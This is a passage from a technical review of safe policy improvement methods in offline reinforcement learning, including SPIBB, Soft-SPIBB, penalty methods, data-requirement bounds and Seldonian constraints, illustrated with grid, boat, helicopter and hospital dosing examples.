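- **δ** matters little. With 25 states and four actions, going from δ = 5% to 0.5% increases the square root by about 4%.
- **The final bracket** is the estimated improvement over the baseline. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies the algorithm may return. If it exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

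An earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues bounds the loss from solving the estimated model directly, but the bound depends on the worst-estimated state-action pair. In all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, that pair's error would have been 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two probability distributions, and the bound would have been too loose to guarantee anything. SPIBB's bound depends instead on a threshold that the user sets. A high threshold strengthens the guarantee by making ζ small, but it leaves most of the baseline unchanged.

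Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) observe in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* that researchers usually choose N∧ by tuning and then compute the possible loss, because the theorem requires such large counts. The experiments below mostly use thresholds between 5 and 20. At these thresholds ζ far exceeds any possible return, so the experiments test whether the copying rule works in settings where the theorem does not predict that it will.

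### Tests on small problems

The first test problem is a five-by-five grid that an agent crosses from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backward 5% of the time. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by γ = 0.95 per step. The baseline's value is 0.4, which corresponds to arriving in roughly 18 steps, and the best possible value is 0.6, which corresponds to roughly ten.

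In each of 100,000 runs, Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy with each method and calculated each policy's true value. They report the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1%, which shows how badly a method can perform when the dataset is unlucky.

Ordinary batch learning beat the baseline on average but stayed well short of the optimum. Its average sometimes fell as the datasets grew, plausibly because a larger log adds the first records of actions that a smaller one lacked. In the worst 1% of runs, its policies were very bad, sometimes even with large datasets. Both versions of SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in the worst 1%, except that the strict version fell slightly below it with low thresholds and only ten trajectories. With N∧ = 20, both were safe and came close to the optimum on large datasets. The relaxed version did better than the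 strict one, although it has no proof.

Some of the competing methods were at a disadvantage. The high-confidence test of Thomas and colleagues did best with δ = 0.9, which allows a bad policy nine times out of ten, so its near-safe results are weak evidence of how it would perform at a setting a user would choose. Two other methods include a check that returns the baseline unless the new policy is provably better. No new policy passed this check, and Laroche and colleagues reported the unchecked policies instead. With the check, both methods would always have returned the baseline, so they would have been safe but would not have improved on it.

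The second set of problems had 50 states, four actions per state and randomly generated transitions, which made it possible to vary the baseline from near random to near optimal. With a poor baseline, ordinary batch learning was safe and better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets because it copied a policy that almost any change would improve. With a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. "Safe" here allows for some loss. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the optimum 1, Laroche and colleagues regard −0.5 as a good result in this setting, and they point out that the theorem permits a loss of ζ.

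### Data from a different policy

Laroche and colleagues also repeated the grid experiment with data from a policy that moved at random, while still copying the original baseline on doubtful pairs. The theorem does not cover this case. SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods, but it was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories. Ordinary batch learning improved greatly and became safe at 100 trajectories, because random moves leave fewer pairs with only one or two records.

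On random data, the strict version did slightly better than the relaxed one. When a competent baseline collects the data, the actions it rarely takes tend to be bad, so dropping them, as the relaxed version can, is usually right even if the evidence is thin. In random data, a low count doesn't suggest that an action is bad.

The result is only mildly reassuring for a hospital that wants to combine last year's charts with this year's protocol. Random data covers the whole grid, so it is about the easiest substitute for the baseline's own log. Charts from a different protocol could have large gaps in the states that patients reach under the new one.

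### Problems too large to count

In a problem with continuous measurements, no two states are exactly the same, so counting exact repeats is useless. Laroche and colleagues used a *pseudo-count* for a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts. A past record counts toward the current state-action pair only if it has the same action, and its weight falls from 1 to 0 as the distance between the two states grows. A neural network learns the action values. Its training targets assume that the policy will later take doubtful actions with the baseline's probabilities and give the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.

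The baseline was a partly trained network with some added randomness. On 10,000 recorded transitions, an ordinary deep learning method did much worse than the baseline on average, and the worst tenth of its runs scored the minimum, −1. The SPIBB version improved on the baseline's average with any threshold of at least 1, and on its worst tenth with thresholds of at least 8. These figures come from 300 runs per setting. The advantage persisted with noisier helicopter motion.

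The method depends on a sensible measure of distance between states. Laroche and colleagues chose a task that has one, since states with similar positions and velocities behave alike. It is much less clear how to measure the distance between two patients when one has worse kidney function and the other has lower blood pressure.

No safety theorem covers the helicopter. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note that existing guarantees mostly apply to offline problems with countable states. They prove similar guarantees for neural networks that learn online, provided each update stays close to the current policy, and their algorithm matched or beat strong standard methods on 57 Atari games. But their guarantee compares each policy with the one just before it, and the algorithm collects new data with every policy it adopts, which a ward with a fixed log can't do.

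### Minimizing regret against the baseline

SPIBB grew out of work by Petrik and colleagues, who looked for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline and called this minimizing *robust baseline regret*. In one of their examples, the baseline makes a mistake in a well-understood state and acts correctly in a poorly understood one. Depending on the environment, the best policy earns 11 or −9 and the baseline earns 10 or −10. The best policy is ahead by 1 in both cases because the two policies act alike in the uncertain state, so the uncertainty cancels. The SPIBB proof depends on a similar cancellation.

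Since the exact problem is NP-hard, Petrik and colleagues solve an easier one by assuming that the estimated transitions for the baseline's own actions have no error. The baseline's value is then known, and the remaining problem is a standard one solvable in polynomial time. They justify the assumption by noting that the baseline usually produced the data, so its actions are the best recorded.

This assumption is reasonable for a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, which is the case they study. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes each action some of the time, the assumption removes the uncertainty about every action, and the method becomes ordinary batch learning. That rules out the method for most human baselines, because different doctors on a ward will eventually try most of the plausible doses.

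Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on a 36-state model of customers using a website, averaging over 40 runs. Even with few samples, it improved on the baseline, while simply solving the estimated model could give a much worse policy. The samples came from a random policy, so the method worked without the condition that justifies its main assumption. The method also did best in most cases on a battery-trading problem where only energy prices were uncertain, but that comparison averages five runs, too few to reveal occasional bad failures.

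### Penalizing rare actions

Another option is to make rare actions less attractive. In an appendix, Petrik and colleagues subtract a penalty from the estimated reward of every state-action pair:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,e(s,a)$$

R_max is the largest possible reward, and e(s,a) bounds the error in the estimated transitions. This bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the count. The penalty is large enough that, with high probability, a policy's value in the adjusted model does not exceed its true value. If that pessimistic value is still higher than the most optimistic value for the baseline, the new policy is safe.

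This requires very large penalties. On a problem with 25 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, a state-action pair with 100 records has a penalty of about 13 times the largest reward. Petrik and colleagues describe the method as extremely conservative. Scholl and colleagues explain that later work instead uses a penalty of κ/√N, where N is the count and the user tunes κ. The tuned method can work well, but it no longer has the guarantee. On the five-by-five grid, the best κ was 0.003, which makes the penalty for 100 records about 45,000 times smaller than the theory requires.

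The method is also sensitive to κ. In Laroche and colleagues' grid experiment, it behaved like ordinary batch learning when κ was 0.002 or lower. When κ was 0.004 or higher, it learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most records, and never went to the goal. At 0.003, its average performance was among the best of all the methods, but some runs on small datasets were still disastrous.

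The four-dose example shows why the result is sensitive to κ. If the choice of dose ends the episode, so that values equal rewards, a κ below about 0.48 gives every patient dose B and a slightly larger one gives every patient dose C. No value of κ recovers the baseline's mixture of doses. Unlike SPIBB, a penalty discourages actions with few records rather than departures from a policy that people already trust.

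Scholl and colleagues divide methods for safe policy improvement into those that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions and those that restrict which policies the learner may choose. In 10,000 runs on each of two test problems, the penalizing methods generally had better average performance, especially with plenty of data. The restricting methods generally did better in the worst 1% of runs, most clearly when data were scarce. One penalizing method, which estimates the variance of each action's value, was the safest of all on one problem when given enough data. It did poorly on the other, in which a boat tries to float as close as possible to a waterfall without going over.

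### Soft-SPIBB and its failed proof

A hard threshold treats nine records and ten records completely differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget. In every state, the new policy π must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon$$

where e(s,a) again shrinks with the square root of the count. Large changes to well-recorded actions are cheap, and small changes to rare ones are affordable. Strict SPIBB is the special case in which the price of changing a doubtful action is infinite.

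The practical version of the algorithm repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest value to whichever action offers the largest gain per unit of error, until the budget runs out. In the four-dose example, let the error for each dose be 1/√N, or about 0.14 for A, 0.58 for B, 0.16 for C and 0.71 for D. With a budget of 0.2, the algorithm first moves all of D's probability to C, which uses 0.09 of the budget. It uses the rest to move probability from A to C and ends at about (0.02, 0.30, 0.68, 0), close to the relaxed version of SPIBB. With a budget of 0.5, it can remove all of A's probability and still shift some from C to the promising but barely tested B, which neither version of SPIBB would ever do. It then ends at about (0, 0.7, 0.3, 0).

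On the random 50-state problems with a strong baseline, Soft-SPIBB outperformed both versions of SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It also did better on the helicopter task, where it was less sensitive to its settings.

Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety theorems. The first applies only to policies whose actions in every state are at least as good, on average, as the baseline's, judged by the baseline's values in the estimated model. The full algorithm does not enforce this condition after its first round of improvement. The second theorem was meant to cover the full algorithm, but it also assumes that the average error at the next state-action pair is at most κ times the error at the current pair, for some constant κ smaller than 1/γ. (This κ is unrelated to the penalty.) With γ = 0.95, the average error may grow by only about 5% per step.

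Scholl and colleagues found a simple problem in which this assumption is false. The starting state has a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. Suppose n = 2 and the log contains 100 episodes. The starting state then has 100 records, and if the episodes split evenly, each final state has 50. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so the error at the next step is √2, or about 1.41, times as large, which exceeds the allowed 1.05. An uneven split makes the average error even larger. More data do not help, because each episode adds one record to the starting state and only one to the final states combined. With n final states, the average error grows by a factor of at least √n, so for any γ between 0 and 1, a large enough n violates the assumption.

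Some growth in uncertainty is normal even in problems not designed to break the assumption, because the records of a state naturally divide among the states that follow it. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random 50-state problems and found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere for discount factors above 0.6. Typical discount factors are 0.9 or higher. They concluded that nobody can rely on the second theorem. By then, other papers, including the one by Simão and colleagues on estimated baselines, had repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe.

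The counterexample removes the reason to expect similar results from Soft-SPIBB on untested problems. The existing experimental results still stand, and the counterexample does not show that Soft-SPIBB produces bad policies.

### The repaired version

Scholl and colleagues' repair goes back to the first theorem and makes the algorithm satisfy its condition. In every state, the new policy must choose actions that are at least as good on average as the baseline's. They judge this by the returns that followed each action in the log, because they could not see how to apply Hoeffding's inequality to values from the estimated model, as the original proof had done. With probability at least 1 − δ, the repaired algorithm then satisfies, in every state s,

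$$V^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ V^{\pi_b}(s)-\frac{\epsilon\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where V is the value of a policy from state s onward and G_max is an upper bound on the size of any single return.

The proof uses the fact that the difference in value between the new policy and the baseline exactly equals the sum, over the states the new policy visits, of the advantage of its choices there if the baseline takes over afterward. The logged returns estimate this advantage, and the new condition ensures that the estimate is never negative. The budget limits the estimation error in each state to εG_max, and the discounted number of visits adds up to 1/(1 − γ). The argument needs only the values of actions under the baseline, which the log samples directly, so it doesn't matter how uncertainty changes from step to step. However, the returns for each pair must be independent. Two visits to the same state within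 one patient's stay share most of their return, so a careful user would count only one of them.

In the experiments, the repaired algorithm, with its extra condition, did only slightly worse than the original. Another variant did best among the restricting methods. It counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, not decreases. Like the relaxed version of SPIBB, it has no proof of safety.

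These comparisons do not test the repaired guarantee, because Scholl and colleagues chose the settings for performance. They set δ to 1, so the theorem's bound holds with a probability of at least zero. They set ε to 1 or 2, which at γ = 0.95 permits a loss of at least 20 times the largest possible return.

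## How much data the guarantees need

Scholl and colleagues also reversed the experiment, fixing a guarantee first and then measuring how much improvement it allowed. They used Wet Chicken, the boat and waterfall problem, which has 25 positions and five actions. With γ = 0.95, paddling at random has a value of 20.7, this experiment's baseline has a value of 29.5, and the best possible policy has a value of 43.1. They wanted a guarantee that the new policy's value would be at most 8 below the baseline's, with δ = 0.05.

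### The count the theorem requires

Solving SPIBB's safety theorem for the count threshold gives

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

This leaves out the estimated improvement, which is known only after the algorithm runs. Scholl and colleagues shift the rewards so that values center on zero, which gives a V_max of about 20. The fraction is then 80,000 and the logarithm about 25.8, so the policy may change at a state-action pair only if the data contain about 2.07 million records of that pair.

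The number in their paper is 1,832,114. The printed formula has V_max where it should have V_max squared, and as written would give only about 103,000. The published number uses the square, but it matches δ = 0.95, so someone probably entered the confidence level instead of the error rate. This mistake lowers the requirement by 11%, which makes no practical difference.

Even with that much data, the guarantee is weak, because it permits a loss of 8, which would lower the boat's performance to 21.5, less than a point above paddling at random. Reducing the permitted loss to 1 multiplies the data requirement by 64, to about 132 million records per pair.

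Rare actions also reach the threshold slowly. The baseline follows a fixed rule 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the five actions at random, so it takes each action other than the rule's choice in 4% of decisions. SPIBB can't change the policy in a state until at least two actions there pass the threshold, which would require the boat to visit that state about 52 million times. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of this experiment because it would only have returned the baseline.

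The thresholds that worked best in the performance tests were 7 on Wet Chicken and 10 on the random 50-state problems. On Wet Chicken, a threshold of 7 lets the theorem permit a loss of about 4,350. The baseline's value there is 29.5 and no value is below 0, so no policy can lose more than 29.5 and the theorem rules out nothing. Leaving aside any estimated improvement, the permitted loss falls below 29.5 only at about 152,000 records per pair, more than 20,000 times the threshold used.

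These figures assume that the baseline's action probabilities are known. Simão and colleagues show that estimating them from the log adds another error. This error shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, but no choice of threshold can remove it.

### How much improvement is left

With SPIBB excluded, Scholl and colleagues tested DUIPI, which penalizes actions whose estimated values have a high variance, and the repaired version of Soft-SPIBB, which they ran with two error bounds. One is Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of records. The other also uses the variance of the logged returns and has the same form as the capped bound in high-confidence policy improvement. Both versions guarantee a value of at least 21.5 at every dataset size. The table gives the average value in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, for comparison with the baseline's 29.5.

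| Recorded steps | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, variance-based | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Ten thousand steps is a lot of data for a problem with 125 state-action pairs, but it produced almost no improvement over the baseline. With a million steps, the Hoeffding version closed about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the best policy, and the variance-based version closed a little over two fifths. A stricter safety requirement reduces the improvement. When Scholl and colleagues halved the permitted loss from 8 to 4, the variance-based result at a million steps fell from 35.4 to 33.2.

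DUIPI looks much better from 500,000 steps on, where its guaranteed value is well above the baseline. But the guarantee depends on approximations. DUIPI treats the value of each action as normally distributed, ignores correlations between state-action pairs and uses a linear approximation to work out how errors spread from one state to the next. The bound held in every run on this problem, but that doesn't prove it will hold on other problems.

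### Choosing a threshold without seeing the results

Scholl and colleagues chose the thresholds of 7 and 10 by grid search. They tried a range of settings, used the simulator to calculate the true value of each resulting policy, and kept the settings that did best. A ward has one log and no simulator, and offline methods are meant to avoid testing thresholds on patients. The ward could estimate each policy's value by reweighting the log, but the effective sample sizes would again be only a few patients.

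Practice has changed little since. Galesloot and colleagues (2026) call the counts needed for a tight guarantee prohibitively large, and their experiments use a threshold of 7 on Wet Chicken and 3 on everything else.

The usual defense is that the theorem covers the worst possible environment, real problems are milder, and the practical versions rarely fall below the baseline. The Wet Chicken experiment partly supports this. Settings that should have kept the bounds valid in 99% of runs kept them valid in all 10,000, so the bounds are looser than they need to be.

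The helicopter task gives a more direct test, because the thresholds there were tiny. Simão and colleagues ran SPIBB with the true baseline on 1,000 datasets of each size:

| Transitions in the log | Threshold | Runs that beat the baseline's average | SPIBB's average | SPIBB's 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |

The baseline averaged 2.27. The defense holds up well on the larger datasets, where even the first percentile is above the baseline. On the smaller ones, about 7% of runs fell below it. A user there could have been 95% confident of losing no more than 0.4, but not of avoiding loss altogether. Simão and colleagues also found that results with estimated baselines changed little across thresholds between 0.5 and 5, which makes the lack of a grid search less worrying on this task.

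Engelen and colleagues tested five problems, using 1,024 random seeds for each and a threshold of 200. In three of the problems, some runs still ended below the baseline, and the largest losses came with their own variant of SPIBB. They point out that every loss stayed within the permitted ζ. In one of the three, a taxi simulation, the permitted ζ was about 2,895, which is so large that staying within it gives little assurance.

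A threshold of 3 was enough on one problem and 200 was not enough on another, and someone with only a log can't tell which kind of problem they have. The choice of test problems may also make the methods look better than they are. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) reviewed benchmarks from the wider field of offline learning in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* and found that promising results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider this way of collecting data unrealistic and think it steers research toward algorithms that exploit it.

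SPIBB's benchmark results are a decent reason to prefer it to ordinary batch learning, but they don't support the 1 − δ confidence level. A hospital board that is told "95% confidence" at a threshold of 7 is relying on the method's performance in helicopter and boat benchmarks, because the theorem doesn't justify that figure at that threshold.

### Coverage: a long log of the same decision

The number of records per state-action pair depends on the length of the log and on how often the logged policy took each action. If the policy never takes an action in some state, even a long log will contain no records of that pair.

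Scholl and colleagues faced this problem when they designed their baseline. Their rule for the boat was to head for the middle of the river and paddle back once there. Because that rule always picks the same action in a given position, they added random moves to get records of the other four actions. With 10% random moves, as in their performance tests, each alternative comes up in 2% of decisions, so a position needs about 350 visits to produce seven records of each.

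Real operators are often closer to deterministic than that. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) includes a resource-gathering problem whose baseline takes each non-optimal action with probability 1 in 100,000. At that rate, it takes about 700,000 visits to a single state to record any given one of these actions seven times. A ward whose doctors all follow the same written protocol would produce a similar log, and SPIBB could use it to improve almost nothing.

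Methods that learn a model of the environment and check its average accuracy can miss the gap. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which the logged policy almost never enters one region. Errors there hardly affect the average, so training doesn't correct them. The model assigns a reward of 20 to a place where the true reward is negative, and the best policy according to the model goes straight there.

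One might hope to fix coverage by choosing a better logging policy in advance. Xiao and colleagues prove that this isn't enough in general. They consider a learner that must pick one policy before any data come in, run it unchanged and then find a policy within ε of the best. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is at least of the order of

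$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

A combination lock illustrates why the data requirement can be exponential. Suppose only one unknown sequence of ten actions leads to the reward, with ten possible actions at each step. Choosing actions at random is then about the best fixed policy, and it succeeds once in ten billion tries. A learner that can adjust its exploration as it goes can record how far it got, so it needs only a polynomial number of episodes. Starting from a nearly optimal policy doesn't remove the exponential requirement.

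This result is about finding a near-optimal policy. Safe improvement is much easier because returning the baseline always counts as success, so the theorem doesn't imply that a safe method needs ten billion patients. However, it shows that even a huge passive log may allow only a small improvement. The problem also becomes manageable if either the number of states or the episode length is small, as in a treatment with two or three decisions.

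### Tighter bounds

The 2^|S| term in SPIBB's theorem makes the required count grow roughly in proportion to the number of states, even if each action has only a few possible outcomes.

Wienhöft and colleagues remove it by rewriting every transition as a chain of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a patient may be stable, worse or dead the next day. The rewritten process first settles whether the patient is stable and, if not, whether the patient is worse or dead. The intermediate steps carry no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its value. The rewritten process has more states, up to |S|²|A| of them, but each step has at most two outcomes. The logarithm in the formula becomes

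$$\ln\frac{8\,|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

and the required count now grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The rewriting happens entirely inside the proof. The algorithm and the log stay as they were, and the user needs no new knowledge of the environment.

For Wet Chicken, the requirement falls from 2.07 million records per pair to about 1.18 million. Wienhöft and colleagues then replace the general inequality with one designed for two outcomes. It starts from a uniform prior over the unknown probability and uses the beta distribution obtained by updating that prior with the counts. This lowers the requirement to roughly 870,000.

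The reduction in required data is greater for larger problems. With 100 states, four actions, V_max = 1, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million records per state-action pair, the two-outcome version about 21 million and the beta version about 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues describe the reduction from the two-outcome version as tenfold at around this size, but their formulas give a factor of about five. They say that such numbers are still infeasible in practice.

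In their experiments, they therefore take a conventional small threshold, compute the loss that the old theorem permits there, and find the smaller threshold at which the new theorem permits the same loss. On the five-by-five grid, SPIBB with the beta-based threshold began to beat the baseline with about half as much data. Performance improved, but the guarantee is as uninformative as before, and a user could have had the same gain by lowering the threshold.

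The variance-based bound in the Wet Chicken table is another such tightening. At a million steps, it raised the worst-case result from 32.1 to 35.4 with the same guarantee. It requires a known upper limit on returns, which Scholl and colleagues had because they knew the simulator. With only a few records, it is looser than Hoeffding's inequality.

### Pooling records that share a probability

Sometimes different state-action pairs depend on the same unknown number. If a robot slips with the same probability on every icy square, then 50 squares with four records each provide 200 records for estimating that probability. Engelen and colleagues extend SPIBB to use this shared structure. The user labels each transition with a formula, such as p for slipping and 1 − p for not slipping, without needing to know p. The algorithm pools the counts of all pairs whose labels match and compares the pooled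 count with the threshold.

They also remove some actions before looking at any data. If the best possible outcome of an action is worse than what the agent can guarantee without it, no optimal policy will use that action, so it doesn't matter how often the action appears in the data. This check requires only the rewards and a list of possible transitions. A stricter version that uses the transition probabilities themselves was impractical. One solver ran for six hours and found no actions to remove, and another had not produced an answer after twelve.

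Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and on rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by about as much where it applied. Combining the two techniques gave the largest improvement on the taxi problem, where both work.

When a shared probability is estimated wrongly, the error affects every place that uses it, which is why the pooled version had the more severe losses. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed these losses and kept the saving in data. The assumption that probabilities are shared is a bigger worry outside engineered systems. A roboticist may know that the same motor fails at the same rate in two positions, but nobody knows that two kinds of sepsis patient respond to a steroid with the same probability. If they don't, pooling produces a biased estimate that more records will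 not correct.

Galesloot and colleagues use a different kind of prior knowledge. Besides the list of unsafe states, their shield needs a list of target states and a map of which transitions can occur. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. When data are scarce, most of the shield's benefit probably comes from the map. The shield estimates each transition probability with a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, and in a maze of that size the margin is larger than 1 after three records of a state-action pair. Reducing it to 0.1 would take at least 800 records per pair.

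### World models with small policy updates

Delgrange and colleagues replace the count for each pair with two conditions. First, a learned model of the environment, or *world model*, must predict rewards and next states accurately on average over the situations that the current policy meets. Second, each update must keep the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one between 2 − C and C in every state, for some C below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, an action that the current policy takes 40% of the time must stay between about 38% and 42%. The policy then can't shift much of its time to regions that the model's training data barely covers, which is what went wrong in the example with the false reward of 20.

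Their theorem bounds the loss by the average prediction error, multiplied by the average episode length and by a factor that grows as the update approaches the limit. The multiplier is large. With γ = 0.95, episodes of 100 steps, a maximum change of 2% and a model that predicts the next state perfectly but misjudges rewards by 0.001 on average, the bound is about 5.6. For comparison, a policy that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a value of 20. The theorem assumes that episodes eventually end and that the world model is smooth, meaning that nearby states in its internal representation behave alike.

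The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, penalizes updates beyond the limit but doesn't forbid them. It predicted transitions more accurately than a comparable method without the restriction. In a small maze where two cells look interchangeable under the current policy but require different actions, DeepSPI learned to tell them apart and scored about 8, while a standard algorithm merged them and scored about 4.8.

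None of this measures a reduction in the logged data needed, because DeepSPI doesn't work from a fixed log. Delgrange and colleagues tried a variant that trains the policy on trajectories generated by the world model. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the standard methods, and it still needed fresh data to train the world model.

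## What a log can show about the logged policy's own safety

If a ward's usual dosing seriously harms one patient in 200, a new policy that harms just as many counts as no worse, and the allowed slack permits harm to a few more. The hospital therefore needs separate evidence that the old policy was acceptable. The most obvious evidence would be a long log with no disasters.

### How much a clean log proves

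Suppose each episode independently ends in a serious harm with probability p. The chance that n episodes contain no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% for some value of p, a clean log rules out that value with 95% confidence. The largest p that remains possible is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean episodes, the harm rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean episodes. A ward that treats 500 sepsis patients a year would need six years to log 3,000 episodes and 6,000 years to log three million.

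Drug regulators use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that it can make a harm look more common than it is. A short log with no recorded harm therefore does not show whether the policy is safe or dangerous.

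The n in the formula is the number of independent episodes, so ten daily decisions about one patient count as one episode. If 3,000 patients come from 30 hospitals, and the harm comes from a fault that affects either everyone at a hospital or nobody, then n is 30 and the limit is 10%.

The limit on a new policy's harm rate can be much looser than the limit on the logged policy's, because the log has the least evidence about the actions that the new policy would take more often. Suppose each episode has one decision and the logged policy chose action B 10% of the time. Then 3,000 episodes without harm include only 300 with B, which bounds B's harm rate at 1%. A new policy that always chooses B could harm ten patients in 1,000, although the same log limits the logged policy to one.

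### Harm that never reaches the log

When investigators report no serious adverse effects from a treatment, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If staff record a fraction d of all harms, the upper limit on the harm rate becomes 3/(dn). With d = 20%, 3,000 episodes with no recorded harm give a limit of 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

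For some harms, d is zero. A hospital log that ends at discharge contains no trace of muscle weakness that a physiotherapist diagnoses a month later, however many patients it covers. Investigators can't work out d from the log alone, so they need a separate check, such as following up a random sample of patients. If they examined 300 patients properly and found no harm, the upper limit on the harm rate would be 1%, the same as from 3,000 clean charts on a ward where staff record a tenth of harms.

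Readers of a log also need to know whether an empty field means that nothing happened or that nobody checked. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies*, which covers a class of drugs that act on RNA, included trials that did not mention some side effects, so it analyzed each side effect using only the trials that reported on it. *Missing data as data* uses the example of burglary. If 99% of a city's residents report that they had no burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but the same report from only 10% of residents, with no answer from the rest, is much weaker evidence. A log can also show no problems because someone whose actions it does not record kept catching the policy's mistakes.

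Averages also hide harm, even when the records are complete. If 60 of the 3,000 patients were pregnant, a clean log bounds the harm rate for pregnant patients only at 5%. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example from the records of 43,303 Brazilian university students. Three standard models, trained to predict students' early grades from their entrance exam scores, all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.27 points on a four-point scale. The overall average hides these errors because they have opposite signs. The gap was measurable only because the data included each student's gender.

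### Why average return is the wrong test

Suppose a ward scores a success as 1 and any failure as 0, and has a candidate policy with the following outcomes:

| Outcome | Score | Logged policy | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 80% | 82% |
| Ordinary failure | 0 | 19.9% | 17% |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Value** | | **0.80** | **0.82** |

The candidate's average return is higher by 0.02, so with enough data it passes any test of average return, even one that allows no slack. But it causes 10,000 catastrophes per million episodes, compared with the logged policy's 1,000. A confidence bound on the return doesn't detect this increase, since the candidate's average return is in fact higher.

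The natural fix is to give catastrophes a negative score, −C. The logged policy then has a value of 0.80 − 0.001C and the candidate 0.82 − 0.01C, so the candidate is worse whenever C is above about 2.2. Most people would set C far higher than that for a death. But a large penalty makes it harder for any candidate to pass the test. With C = 100, rewards span 101 points instead of one, so Hoeffding's margin is 101 times as wide.

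A penalty also has no effect on harms that don't appear in the data. If 1% of episodes under the candidate contain a catastrophe, and reweighting leaves the equivalent of 100 such episodes, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them contains one. The candidate's estimated value will then include no penalty.

It is also hard to know in advance how large a penalty is needed. In the grade predictions, a penalty on the gap between men and women left the gap at 0.26 when the penalty's weight was 0.1, and reduced it to 0.04 when the weight was 1.

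### Seldonian algorithms: a separate limit for each harm

Thomas and colleagues take harms out of the objective and turn each one into a constraint. The user defines one or more measures of undesirable behavior, g₁, g₂ and so on, each of which is positive when the behavior is unacceptable, and picks an error probability for each. The algorithm must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g_i(\text{returned solution}) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

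where the probability is again over datasets. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Most of them work like the high-confidence test of a new policy, except that the candidate has to pass a separate test for every constraint. The error probabilities add up, so a user with two constraints at 5% accepts up to a 10% chance of breaking at least one.

In the grade predictor example, the user set an absolute limit: the gap between men and women had to be at most 0.05 points, with 95% confidence. The Seldonian versions had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 points and were slightly less accurate overall.

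For policies, the user supplies a second return function that scores harm, which can be as simple as −1 for an episode with a catastrophe and 0 for any other. The algorithm may then return only policies whose expected harm is no greater than the logged policy's. The candidate in the table would violate this constraint, since its catastrophe rate is 0.9 percentage points higher. The user has to recognize a bad outcome but doesn't need to know which policies cause it.

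The main experiment for policies used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The policy calculates how much insulin to inject before a meal from two settings that a doctor chooses for each patient. A log recorded the patient's glucose every minute, under settings drawn at random from the doctor's range. The algorithm could replace that range with any of 27 narrower ones. The return penalized high and low blood sugar and gave low readings twice the weight. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not get worse, with δ = 0.05.

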